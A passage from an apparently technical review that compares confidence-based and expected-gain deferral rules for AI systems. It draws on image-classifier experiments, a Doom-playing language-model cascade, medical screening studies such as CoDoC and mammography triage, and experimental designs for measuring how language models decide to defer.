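The paper presents all of these results as curves and doesn't give the gaps in numbers. It establishes the direction of each effect in settings designed to reveal it, but not whether the effects would matter in a clinic.

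### How large the gaps are

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) repeated the dog experiment, published the figures, and added a learned rule. To build it, they weighted each record once by how well the model did on it and once by how well the fallback did, then trained a scorer to tell the two weightings apart. The rule sends a case to the fallback if the case looks typical of the fallback's successes but not of the model's.

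This is similar but not identical to the gain rule. Each weight is exp(−loss/γ), where γ is the temperature. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label, as γ approaches zero, the scorer ranks cases by (q − p)/(q + p), the gain divided by the sum of the two accuracies. A case with p = 0.10 and q = 0.20 then scores 0.33 and ranks above a case with p = 0.60 and q = 0.90, which scores 0.20, although the second case's gain is three times as large. At the temperature of 0.5 used in the main experiments, the two cases would nearly tie.

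The table gives accuracy in per cent. The model alone scored 67.57%.

| Fallback | Share deferred | Random | Confidence | MaxProb | Diff-01 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (70.79% alone) | 25% | 68.38 | 70.01 | 70.36 | 70.17 | 70.17 |
| | 50% | 69.18 | 70.92 | 71.01 | 71.01 | 70.96 |
| Dog specialist, 4% of other pictures (43.07% alone) | 25% | 61.45 | 63.69 | 65.25 | 66.12 | 66.46 |
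| | 50% | 55.32 | 56.87 | 59.49 | 61.23 | 61.61 |
| | 75% | 49.20 | 48.28 | 52.32 | 53.86 | 54.26 |
| Dog specialist, 2% of other pictures (34.10% alone) | 25% | 59.20 | 62.94 | 64.79 | 65.42 | 65.93 |
| | 50% | 50.84 | 54.44 | 57.48 | 58.57 | 59.18 |

With the generalist, the best learned rule beat the confidence rule by 0.35 percentage points at a 25% budget, or about 140 pictures in a test set of 40,000. At a 50% budget, the gap was 0.09 points. The confidence rule beat random deferral by more than 1.6 points at both budgets, so using the model's confidence gave most of the accuracy gain from choosing which pictures to defer.

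With the specialists, the learned rules in the table were ahead by 1.6 to 4.7 points at budgets of 25% and 50%. At 75% with the 4% specialist, the confidence rule did worse than random deferral. This is probably because the pictures it kept, which the model was surest of, were also the easiest for the specialist, so keeping them avoided few specialist errors.

However, every rule in the specialist rows scores below the model's own 67.57%. Soen and colleagues also report accuracy on the non-dog pictures, which was 67.14% for the model and 38.27% for the 4% specialist. Dogs make up 119 of the 1,000 classes, so the totals imply that on dogs the model was right about 71% of the time and the specialist about 79%. Deferring all the dog pictures and no others would send 12% of the pictures to the specialist and raise accuracy to about 68.5%. Deferring a non-dog picture lowers the chance of a correct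 answer by 29 points on average. A rule that must defer 25% of all pictures has to include non-dog pictures amounting to at least 13% of the total, and the specialist is mostly worse at those.

These rows mainly measure how well a rule limits the loss of accuracy once it has to defer too much. A rule that follows the triage theorem would leave the surplus budget unused, and a designer who can do that would gain less than one point from recognising dogs. At a 25% budget, the confidence rule scores 3.9 points lower than no deferral. The largest mistake is deferring to this fallback on low confidence without checking how accurate the fallback is. A designer who knew its overall accuracy was 43% would have enough information to see the problem.

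A rule that deferred every dog picture to the specialist and filled the rest of a 25% deferral budget with other pictures at random would score about 64.7%. The density-ratio rule scored 66.46%, so it must also have selected many pictures on which the specialist did little harm.

Deferral to a specialist did raise accuracy in some of the other tests, though only slightly on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes. The fallback there was a network that specialised in melanoma and ordinary moles. The model alone classified about 76.0% of the images correctly. With half of the images deferred, Diff-01 reached 76.4% and random deferral reached 74.2%. Soen and colleagues describe the confidence rule's performance in this setting as extremely bad.

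### The case for the confidence rule

The confidence rule needs no records of the fallback's answers, and errors in an estimated gain may lower accuracy by more than the ideal gain rule would raise it. We can use the published figures to check how often that happens.

With the generalist, rules that used the fallback's record scored below the confidence rule several times. Soen and colleagues tested a two-stage learning method adapted from earlier work, and at a 25% budget it scored 69.37%, compared with 70.01% for the confidence rule. It also trailed the confidence rule with both specialists, by 1.6 and 1.8 points. So access to the fallback's record doesn't by itself make a rule better.

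A version of the density-ratio rule with a mathematical guarantee did even worse. The guarantee is that, for suitable pairs of temperatures, the rule approaches the optimal one as its training loss approaches the minimum. Each pair is right for only one fee. With temperatures of 0.5 for the model and 0.1 for the fallback, that fee is about 0.16, which is high when the fallback is only three points better on average. At a 25% budget this version scored 68.22%, slightly worse than random deferral and 1.8 points worse than the confidence rule. The guarantee doesn't cover moving the threshold to meet a fixed budget.

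Diff-01 failed for a different reason. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a dog specialist on dog pictures and 8% of the other pictures, which made the gain from deferring harder to predict. Although the scorer had only two small hidden layers, it fitted its 10,000 training records well but did poorly on new pictures. Most clinics would have far fewer records for one dermatologist.

Soen and colleagues found that Diff-01 performed poorly on PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images, where the fallback specialised in three tumour-related classes. At a 25% budget, Diff-01 scored 84.94%, compared with 87.09% for MaxProb and about 85.0% for the model alone. They suggest overfitting as the cause. A shortage of records can't be the whole explanation, because the scorer had about 10,000 on PathMNIST and only about 1,000 on DermaMNIST, where Diff-01 did well, although its results varied more from one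 training run to the next.

On ordinary CIFAR-100, the better rule depended on the budget. At a 25% budget, Diff-01 scored 65.31% and the confidence rule 65.11%, while at 50% the confidence rule led 68.17% to 67.91%. The ranges that Soen and colleagues report show only the variation from retraining the scorer, with both networks fixed. A different pair of networks could easily reverse gaps this small.

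These failures support the confidence rule when the fallback is about equally good on all inputs. The ideal gain rule then has almost no advantage, so small estimation errors can cancel it. With the dog specialists, the advantage was large enough that some of it remained despite imperfect estimates. MaxProb did much worse than Diff-01 but still beat the confidence rule at every budget in the table.

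The number of records a clinic needs depends on what it wants to know. If the model and the dermatologist make their mistakes independently within each of the four lesion types in the earlier example, exactly one of them is right on half of the type A lesions. With 50 type A records, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 10 percentage points, so the clinic couldn't tell a gain of −5 points from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 800 type A records.

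At a 50% budget, the clinic mainly needs to know that type C should be deferred before type A, not the exact gain for each. The true gains differ by 22 points. With 50 records of each type, the estimated gains would be in the wrong order about 3% of the time, and with 10 of each, about 20% of the time. The confidence rule always puts them in the wrong order. A few dozen records can be enough when the fallback's strengths follow known groups and the differences are large. Many more are needed if the groups must also be found from the data, as in Diff-01.

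A clinic with too few records for either purpose can still check the confidence rule. It can have the dermatologist label a sample of the model's least confident photographs, establish the correct diagnoses and compare the dermatologist's accuracy with the model's. If the dermatologist is no more accurate, deferring those photographs wastes the budget. This check would have exposed the problem with the dog specialist, though it wouldn't find the best cases to defer.

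### A fast model and a reasoning model

The experiments so far all concern image classifiers. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave language models to future research, but they mention earlier work by Narayan and others in which a small language model's confidence could predict which of its answers a larger one would correct. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) studies a cascade of this kind for the computer game Doom. Its first models are fast decision models, which read a short description of the game and choose from a list of commands in one step, giving each command a probability. The fallback is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

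The offline test used 600 questions from 42 games. A program with fixed rules supplied the correct answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that program, and a good human player might sometimes disagree with it. The reasoning model agreed with it on 69% of the questions. Bailo deferred the 30% of questions on which each fast model was least confident and compared the result with random deferral of the same number:

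| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | +15 (11 to 19) |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 59% | 0.87 | 72% | +11 (6 to 18) |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | +5 (2 to 8) |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 (−4 to 1) |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 (−6 to 2) |
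| doomGemma, trained on the game | 86% | 0.86 | 84% | +3 (1 to 6) |

Among the five models with similar accuracy, the gain over random deferral followed AUROC closely. The two with the least informative confidence gained nothing, although one of them was the most accurate of the five. Across nine untrained models, each tested with two ways of ordering the commands, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain was 0.87. The 18 results are not independent, since each model appears twice.

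doomGemma shows how a good deferral signal can still lead to a bad decision. Its AUROC was nearly the same as that of Laya-v3, and deferring by confidence beat deferring at random. But no amount of deferral raised accuracy above the 86% it achieved alone. On all the questions together, the reasoning model was 17 points worse than doomGemma. On the 30% where doomGemma was least confident, it was roughly 7 points worse, judging by the drop from 86% to 84%. The confidence rule had found the questions on which deferring did the least harm, and the expected gain on them was still negative.

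Bouchard's identity helps explain why doomGemma also gained less over random deferral than Laya-v3. The identity's first term, which depends on the model's accuracy and AUROC, is 0.043 for doomGemma and 0.090 for Laya-v3. Because doomGemma is right 86% of the time, it makes fewer mistakes that deferring on low confidence could correct.

A fallback model that is less accurate overall can still help if it is more accurate on the questions deferred to it. Bailo repeated the test with another reasoning model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which scored only 50%, partly because it often reached its reasoning limit before answering. The base version of Laya scored 56% alone, but deferring 30% of its questions to Gemma 4 raised accuracy to 67%.

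The base version of Laya got almost every fight right but never chose the exit when the program did. Its confidence was high in fights and low when the program chose the exit. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence distinguished right from wrong choices about as well as a coin flip (AUROC 0.52). Deferring on low confidence worked because confidence separated the kinds of situation Laya handled well from those it handled badly, and the reasoning model handled the latter well enough. When Bailo switched off the reasoning, the fallback's accuracy fell to 58%, and 97% of its errors were choices to pick up an item, the typical mistake of the fast models. The gain over random deferral fell from 15 points to 7.

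The headline figure for Laya is somewhat inflated because the model and the 30% rate were chosen on the same questions used to measure the gain. Bailo's correction makes those choices on half of the games and measures the gain on the other half. With this correction, the gain is 13 points over random deferral (interval 8 to 18) and 5 points over the better of the two models alone (interval −12 to 11). When the commands appeared in random order, the gain over random deferral fell to 8 points, and the cascade did worse than the reasoning model alone. These results are good evidence that deferring by confidence beats random deferral, but only weak evidence that the cascade beats both of its models.

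Bailo also let the models play, which tests the assumption that decisions don't affect later cases. The base version of Laya, which answered 56% of the recorded questions correctly, stood still throughout all three games it played alone. With a switch that could call the reasoning model, it moved and visited an average of 66 squares of the map. When the switch instead triggered a fixed instruction to explore, it visited 81 squares but died more often, and no version reached the exit.

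The program that supplied the correct answers never recommends exploring, so the command that mattered most in play could not earn credit on the recorded questions. The reasoning model was also too slow for the offline rule, which would have needed it for 30% of the decisions at a rate of two decisions a second. The differences in play are tentative because each version played only three games, but a deferral curve from stored answers did not show that Laya would stand still.

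Bailo did not test a rule that estimates the fallback's accuracy on each question. The Doom results show when a confidence rule beats random deferral, including a case where it clearly should not have deferred at all. The direct comparisons between confidence and a learned estimate of the accuracy gain come from the image experiments, where most of the difference depended on the fallback's training data.

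## Evidence from medical screening records

In the image experiments, researchers chose the fallback's training data, which largely determined how much the two rules could differ. Medical screening records let researchers compare the rules using a fallback they did not design, the doctors who originally read the images. A screening programme images thousands of people, most of them healthy, and records each doctor's decision. Biopsies and later visits then show who had the disease. Researchers can replay deferral rules on these records. The skin clinic had too few readings with known outcomes to estimate q(x), but a screening archive can have enough.

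Accuracy is a poor measure of screening performance. In one British test set, 414 of 25,856 women had breast cancer, so a system that declared everyone healthy would be right 98.4% of the time. Studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears. The gain from deferral has two parts as a result, and a designer who wants to combine them into a single number has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

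### Two rankings of eye photographs

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or higher needs a specialist. A neural network estimated the probability m(x) that each photograph was grade 3 or higher. The researchers judged both the doctors and the network against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

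Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. But on about 5% of the photographs, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. Dividing the work between them lowered the error to about 3.5%, an improvement that someone who compared only the averages would miss by automating everything.

Raghu and colleagues tried two practical ways to divide the photographs between the algorithm and the doctors. The simpler one follows the confidence rule and gives doctors the photographs with the highest algorithm uncertainty, m(x)(1 − m(x)), which peaks at 0.25 when m(x) is 0.5 and falls towards zero as m(x) nears 0 or 1. The other is an estimated gain rule, the kind supported by the triage theorem. It uses two additional networks to predict the algorithm's error and the doctors' error, and gives doctors the photographs on which their predicted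 error is lowest relative to the algorithm's.

Ranking by uncertainty and ranking by the predicted difference both did better than full automation or doctors alone, and the predicted difference did better than uncertainty. Raghu and colleagues plot the gap in error rates but don't give a figure for it. They report that the algorithm could take 35% of the photographs without making a mistake when they ranked by uncertainty, and 44% when they ranked by the predicted difference.

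The nine-point gap is only weak support for the gain rule. The doctors have no effect on whether the algorithm makes a mistake on the photographs it keeps, so the error-free share measures abstention rather than deferral. The two rankings also differ in more than their use of q(x). The second replaces m(x)(1 − m(x)) with a trained predictor of the algorithm's errors, so a better estimate of p(x) could explain the whole gap. The paper doesn't include a ranking by predicted algorithm error alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

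The gap also did not appear on a second set of photographs, where ranking by uncertainty gave a slightly larger error-free share than ranking by predicted difference. Raghu and colleagues trace this to one of three training runs, in which two errors appeared a tenth of the way through the ranking by predicted difference. The measure is fragile, since two photographs were enough to reverse the result.

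The estimate of the doctors' error was also indirect. The researchers split the grades for each training photograph into two halves and trained the network to predict whether the halves would disagree. Doctors who all make the same mistake agree with each other, so the network would learn to treat such photographs as easy for them. Ranking by the true errors worked much better than ranking by the predicted ones. No clinic could rank by the true errors, but the result suggests that better estimates would leave fewer mistakes. Raghu and colleagues attribute the 3.5% to "optimal triage" but don't specify which of these rankings produced it.

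### How extra doctors change the result

Part of the improvement comes from giving deferred photographs to more than one doctor. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so each photograph the algorithm handled freed a reading for a deferred one. For example, with 900 photographs and 900 readings, the algorithm could handle 600 photographs and leave three readings for each of the other 300. A majority vote then decides each deferred case, and any spare readings go to the cases ranked hardest.

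If each doctor is right on a photograph with probability 0.8 and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability 0.896. At 0.6 the probability rises only to 0.648, and at 0.4 it falls to 0.352. Adding doctors therefore raises accuracy on photographs that most doctors get right and lowers it on those that most get wrong. This makes q(x) depend on the number of doctors who read the photograph as well as on the case, and that number depends on how many photographs the algorithm takes. The gain has to compare the algorithm with the panel that would read the case, as the triage score in the paper's general framework does.

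The 3.5% thus reflects both better routing and larger panels, and a clinic that sends each deferred photograph to a single doctor should expect a smaller gain. If single doctors read only the 5% of photographs on which they were better, they would have to be 10 points more accurate on these, on average, to lower the overall error by half a point. The comparison between the two rankings is still fair, because both used the same number of readings. Combining doctors and the algorithm also beat using either alone when the budget was two or three readings per photograph, and when the algorithm's grade counted as an additional vote.

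### CoDoC and the gain at each confidence score

The error predictors in the retinopathy study take the network's internal description of the image as input. A hospital that buys a commercial product may get nothing but a score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system for that situation and called it CoDoC. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and works as follows:

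1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed among people with and without the disease, separately for cases that the clinicians called positive and negative. Smooth these distributions so that a handful of unusual cases doesn't dominate.
3. At each score, calculate the clinicians' advantage over the AI, with a chosen weight for sensitivity against specificity.
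4. Mark the ranges of scores where the advantage is positive. These are the deferral ranges.
5. For a new patient, defer if the score falls in one of those ranges. Otherwise use the AI's answer.

Suppose that 1,010 past cases have scores between 0.3 and 0.4, ten of them with cancer, and that the AI calls a case positive only above 0.5. It clears all 1,010 and misses the ten cancers. The clinicians found seven of the ten but also recalled 60 healthy women for further tests. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, deferral in this range gains 140 units and loses 60, so CoDoC would defer. If it counts as much as five, deferral gains 35 and loses 60, and the AI should keep these cases. (The numbers are invented.)

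CoDoC therefore uses the AI's confidence score to estimate the gain from deferral. As under the confidence rule, that score is its only input for a new case, but which scores lead to deferral depends on the clinicians' track record. The score would be enough to keep type A and defer types B and C in the skin clinic example, because each of the four lesion types had its own confidence level. It would not be enough if two types shared a score. If pale and dark lesions were equally common at one score, a dermatologist who is right on 50% of pale lesions and 90% of dark ones would be right on 70% overall. If the model were also right on 70% of each type, CoDoC would estimate no gain from deferring at that score, although deferring only the dark lesions would raise accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

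The breast-screening results below list sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements, while in the United States one reader normally decides. The last row uses a diagnostic AI from a different developer.

| Setting | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC, set for sensitivity | CoDoC, set for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
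| UK, defers to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, defers to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, defers to one reader | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US, other AI, defers to one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | not reported | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The most impressive result came from deferring to British double reading, where the specificity setting matched or beat both the AI and full double reading on both measures. It also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%, since the false-positive rate falls from 3.9% to 3.1%.

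Some of the other claims depend on a generous margin. The study counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was statistically unlikely to be more than five percentage points worse. With deferral to one reader, the specificity setting needed only 0.15 human readings per case, and Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior to that of double reading. Its specificity was 0.4 points higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers in the test set.

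The clinicians' advantage seems to carry over to readers whose past opinions CoDoC has not used. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC separately for each such reader in the British data, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information on age. The AI had much lower specificity than the readers in this group, so the score evidently carried some information about where the readers were better. CoDoC recovered much of the AI's shortfall in this group but did not outperform the reader.

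### Two tuberculosis systems that should not defer

For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged who needed a laboratory test. For three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, while deferring to a radiologist for roughly one in every three or four people. The two strongest systems did not improve significantly.

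Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether better score ranges could have helped these two systems. They let CoDoC learn up to ten separate deferral ranges from the test data. This gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve, though it isn't a fair test of CoDoC. For both systems, that limit was very close to the performance of the AI alone. A confidence rule with a fixed budget would still have sent radiologists the least certain X-rays, just as the cascade built on doomGemma deferred its least certain Doom decisions.

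The paper's abstract concludes that "no deferral strategy" could have significantly improved these two systems, but the test supports this only for strategies based on the scores. Radiologists might still have been better on some recognisable kind of X-ray that gets the same scores as others, and a rule that used the image could identify it.

### Were radiologists better on the cases the AI referred?

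Two studies of breast screening use the AI's confidence to decide which examinations to refer to radiologists. This helps only if radiologists are more accurate than the AI on those examinations.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used mammograms from eight German screening sites. Their system scores each examination for malignancy. It clears examinations that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. At the two sites that had contributed no training data, the main version correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist.

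| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The paper doesn't report the radiologists' accuracy on the referred examinations separately, but we can infer from the totals that they did better than the AI. The AI working alone uses a single threshold that lies between the two referral thresholds, so it gives the same answers as the referral system wherever the AI is confident. The bottom two rows therefore differ only because of the referred examinations, which the AI reads in one row and a radiologist reads in the other. Having radiologists read them raised overall sensitivity by 5.2 points and overall specificity by 3.0, which means that the radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the AI on these examinations.

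Comparing the top and bottom rows in the same way isolates the examinations that the AI kept. On these, the AI did better than a radiologist, adding 2.6 points to overall sensitivity and 1.0 to specificity. The expected gain from deferral was positive where confidence was low and negative where it was high, as the confidence rule requires.

Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds by measuring how well the AI and radiologists performed together on a separate set of examinations. The number of cases referred therefore depended partly on the radiologists' record, although the cases were ordered by the AI's confidence. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this method as a version of their own strategy, CoDoC, without the smoothing. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there were many past cases to learn from. CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn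 from, where many thresholds fit the past cases equally well.

The German data also make the radiologists look more accurate than they were, because the data include only cancers that screening had detected. Cancers that both original readers missed are absent, so the AI could get no credit for finding them.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a similar scheme on 41,469 examinations from the Dutch screening programme. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), their AI produced a probability of malignancy and a separate measure of uncertainty. Two radiologists read every examination with high uncertainty, 61.9% of the total, and the AI decided the rest alone. The scheme detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and recalled almost the same number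 of women.

The best of eight uncertainty measures was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, entropy ranks cases in the same order as m(x)(1 − m(x)), so this measure is close to the simple ranking in the retinopathy study. It separated the AI's reliable answers from its unreliable ones fairly well. The area under the curve for distinguishing cancers from normal examinations was 0.96 when the AI was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain.

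The mammograms in the uncertain group might have been hard for everybody, so a lower figure there doesn't show that radiologists did better on them. Dense breasts, for example, were more common in that group. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a trade-press summary of the study, reports that at matched specificity the AI found fewer of the cancers in the uncertain group than the radiologists did. In the certain group, the AI found 85.4% and the radiologists found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain from deferral was therefore again positive on the referred examinations, and small on the others.

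The same summary shows how much the choice of signal can affect the reduction in workload. A scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists the examinations with the highest malignancy scores had to send 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading. The AI's uncertainty is low for many of the highest-scoring examinations, so having radiologists read them adds little.

Radiologists can also defer to the AI. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested using the AI's opinion only where a radiologist was uncertain. The area under the curve rose from 83.0 for unaided radiologists to 84.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The AI scored 88.1 on the ambiguous cases and 85.9 on all cases. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but there is no sign that the cases radiologists found hard were especially hard for the AI.

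In both programmes, deferring by confidence selected examinations on which radiologists were better. Neither study compared this with deferral based on an estimate of q(x) for each examination, so a gain rule might have selected a better set. CoDoC used the radiologists' record on the British and American mammograms, but its only input for each examination was the AI's score. None of the mammography studies measures how much a rule would gain from recognising the kinds of image that radiologists read well.

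### What old readings leave out

All the deferral results so far come from replays of past readings, which assume that radiologists would make the same decisions if an AI handed them the cases. They made the original decisions during ordinary work, among ordinary cases, without knowing which images were difficult for an AI.

Dvijotham and colleagues assume that the clinician and the AI read independently. Leibig and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the AI's confident answers, and they note that correcting its mistakes would improve on their results. The Dutch study could not capture how radiologists would behave with a different mix of examinations, and it did not measure reading time. If the uncertain mammograms take longer to read, giving radiologists 38% fewer examinations saves less than 38% of their time.

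The cancer rate among referred examinations might not change much. In the Dutch data, it was 8.6 per 1,000 for uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 for certain ones. But radiologists would see fewer easy cases between hard ones, and the old readings can't show whether this would make them more careful or more tired.

### When arbitrators overrule the AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) combined past screening decisions with new ones made by human readers. The study took mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's original opinion with that of an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated under each centre's normal procedure. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sends every case that either reader wants to recall.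 Neither procedure depends on the AI's confidence, but the arbitrators act as a fallback because their decision is final.

After arbitration, the arm with the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the arm with two human readers. Both sensitivities are low because the study also counted cancers that came to light only later, either between screening rounds or at the next round three years on. There were 371 of these. The percentages in the paper translate into the following counts:

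| Later-detected cancers (of 371) | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
| Share upheld | 41% | 25% |

A simulation that assumed arbitrators would uphold every correct recall would have predicted 124 early detections in the AI arm, four times the actual number. Warren and colleagues note that earlier simulations predicted the increase in arbitrations fairly well, but that simulations can't fully predict how readers will decide once they see the AI's opinion.

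Across all types of cancer, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. They also correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They often had reason to doubt the 93 correct recalls. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the boxes the AI uses to mark suspicious areas were in the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could consult but the AI does not analyse. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

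The lower share of upheld recalls doesn't prove that the AI's involvement made the arbitrators less accurate. Cancers that only the AI had flagged were probably fainter, and a pair of readers might have dismissed them whoever had flagged them. To tell the two explanations apart, arbitrators would have to judge the same mammograms without knowing that the AI had flagged them, but Warren and colleagues could not hide the AI's role from them.

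Both explanations create the same difficulty for estimating q(x). The AI changes which cases reach the arbitrators, how many cases they receive, and what they see beside the image. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. An accuracy estimate from the old caseload may not hold for the new one. If the fallback is 90% accurate on some group of cases in archived readings and the model is 85% accurate, a gain rule defers those cases. If the fallback's accuracy then falls to 80% after the handover, deferring them makes the results worse, and the drop would not appear in the old readings.

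Prospective trials include this effect because the readers work with the AI during the trial. *TRUST* (2026), which concerns the safe dismissal of low-risk mammograms, cites the randomised MASAI trial, in which AI-supported triage reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% and maintained the cancer detection rate. This is stronger evidence than a simulation could provide that triage can work in practice. But the trial compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading, so it can't show whether confidence or expected gain is the better signal for triaging cases.

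## How an experiment can tell the two signals apart

The screening studies replayed deferral rules that researchers had written down, but we can only infer a language model's rule from its choices. We can't do that in most experiments, however well they measure confidence, because their fallback is equally accurate on every question.

### When confidence and gain predict the same choices

If the fallback is equally accurate on every input, like the dermatologist in the clinic example, the expected gain is a constant minus p. It is 1 − p if the fallback is always right, and 0.75 − p if it is right 75% of the time. Confidence and expected gain are then collinear, meaning they carry the same information, so a regression can't separate their effects, however much data it has.

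Some otherwise careful experiments have this limitation. In the last phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the prompt described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which fixes q at 1. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had models make a prediction and then either act on it or escalate to a human. The human's recorded decision counted as the correct answer, so q was again 1. The study varied only p, by telling the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind.

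*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a "Delegate Game" in which models have a teammate and see its results on 50 earlier questions. The teammate's accuracy stays the same from question to question, so choices within a single game can't separate confidence from expected accuracy gain. Comparing games with strong and weak teammates can separate them.

Varying q is not enough if q rises and falls with p, as it will when hard questions are hard for everybody. If the correlation between p and q is 0.9, the variance of their estimated effects is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation, so the experiment needs about five times as much data for the same precision.

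### A two-by-two design

The smallest design that separates the signals crosses two levels of p with two levels of q. The deferral rates below are invented, and each column describes a different kind of model.

| p | q | Gain | Follows gain | Follows confidence | Gives q half the weight of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 50% | 82% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 5% | 18% | 10% |
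| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 50% | 18% | 32% |

If the model follows gain, it defers equally often in the two conditions with a gain of 0.1, even though p is 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. If it follows confidence, its deferral rate depends only on p, so replacing a fallback that is 60% accurate with one that is 90% accurate doesn't change how often it defers. Both predictions hold regardless of exactly how the deferral rate varies with the signal.

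All four conditions are worth running. If one model defers whenever the gain is positive and another defers whenever p is below 0.65, they behave differently only when p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, where the first defers and the second does not. An experiment without that condition could not distinguish them.

Researchers can set q by changing how they describe the fallback, but they can only sort questions by p. The best design is to ask the model the same question with each description. Any change in deferral must then come from the description, because the question and the model's ability to answer it stay the same.

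You, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published version of this experiment in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each under 54 conditions that combined a stated expert accuracy of 60%, 80% or 95% with various penalties for asking. Beforehand, they measured the models' confidence with a prompt that didn't mention the expert.

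They also compared conditions in which the expected score from asking was the same. With one point for a correct answer, asking an expert with 80% accuracy at no penalty and asking one with 95% accuracy at a 0.15-point penalty both have an expected score of 0.80. This is a good test of consistency, but when the question is the same, neither confidence nor gain changes between conditions. Each rule therefore predicts the same choice in both, and the comparison can't separate them. An experiment can separate them by keeping the gain fixed while p changes, or by keeping p fixed while q changes.

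### The regression test

With more than two levels of p and q, a regression can use all the data at once:

log-odds of deferring = a − b₁ · p + b₂ · q.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of deferring divided by the chance of not deferring. The constant a sets the model's overall tendency to defer, b₁ measures how strongly deferral depends on the model's own accuracy, and b₂ measures how strongly it depends on the fallback's. The right-hand side equals a + b₂ · (q − p) − (b₁ − b₂) · p. If b₂ = b₁, the last term disappears and only the gain, q − p, matters, as the gain rule predicts. If b₂ = 0, only p matters, as the confidence rule predicts.

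The ratio b₂/b₁ measures how much weight the model gives the fallback's accuracy relative to its own. In the table above, the model that gives q half the weight of p has b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 5, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model gives the fallback's accuracy more weight than its own. If b₁ is zero and b₂ is positive, the model's deferral depends only on the fallback's accuracy.

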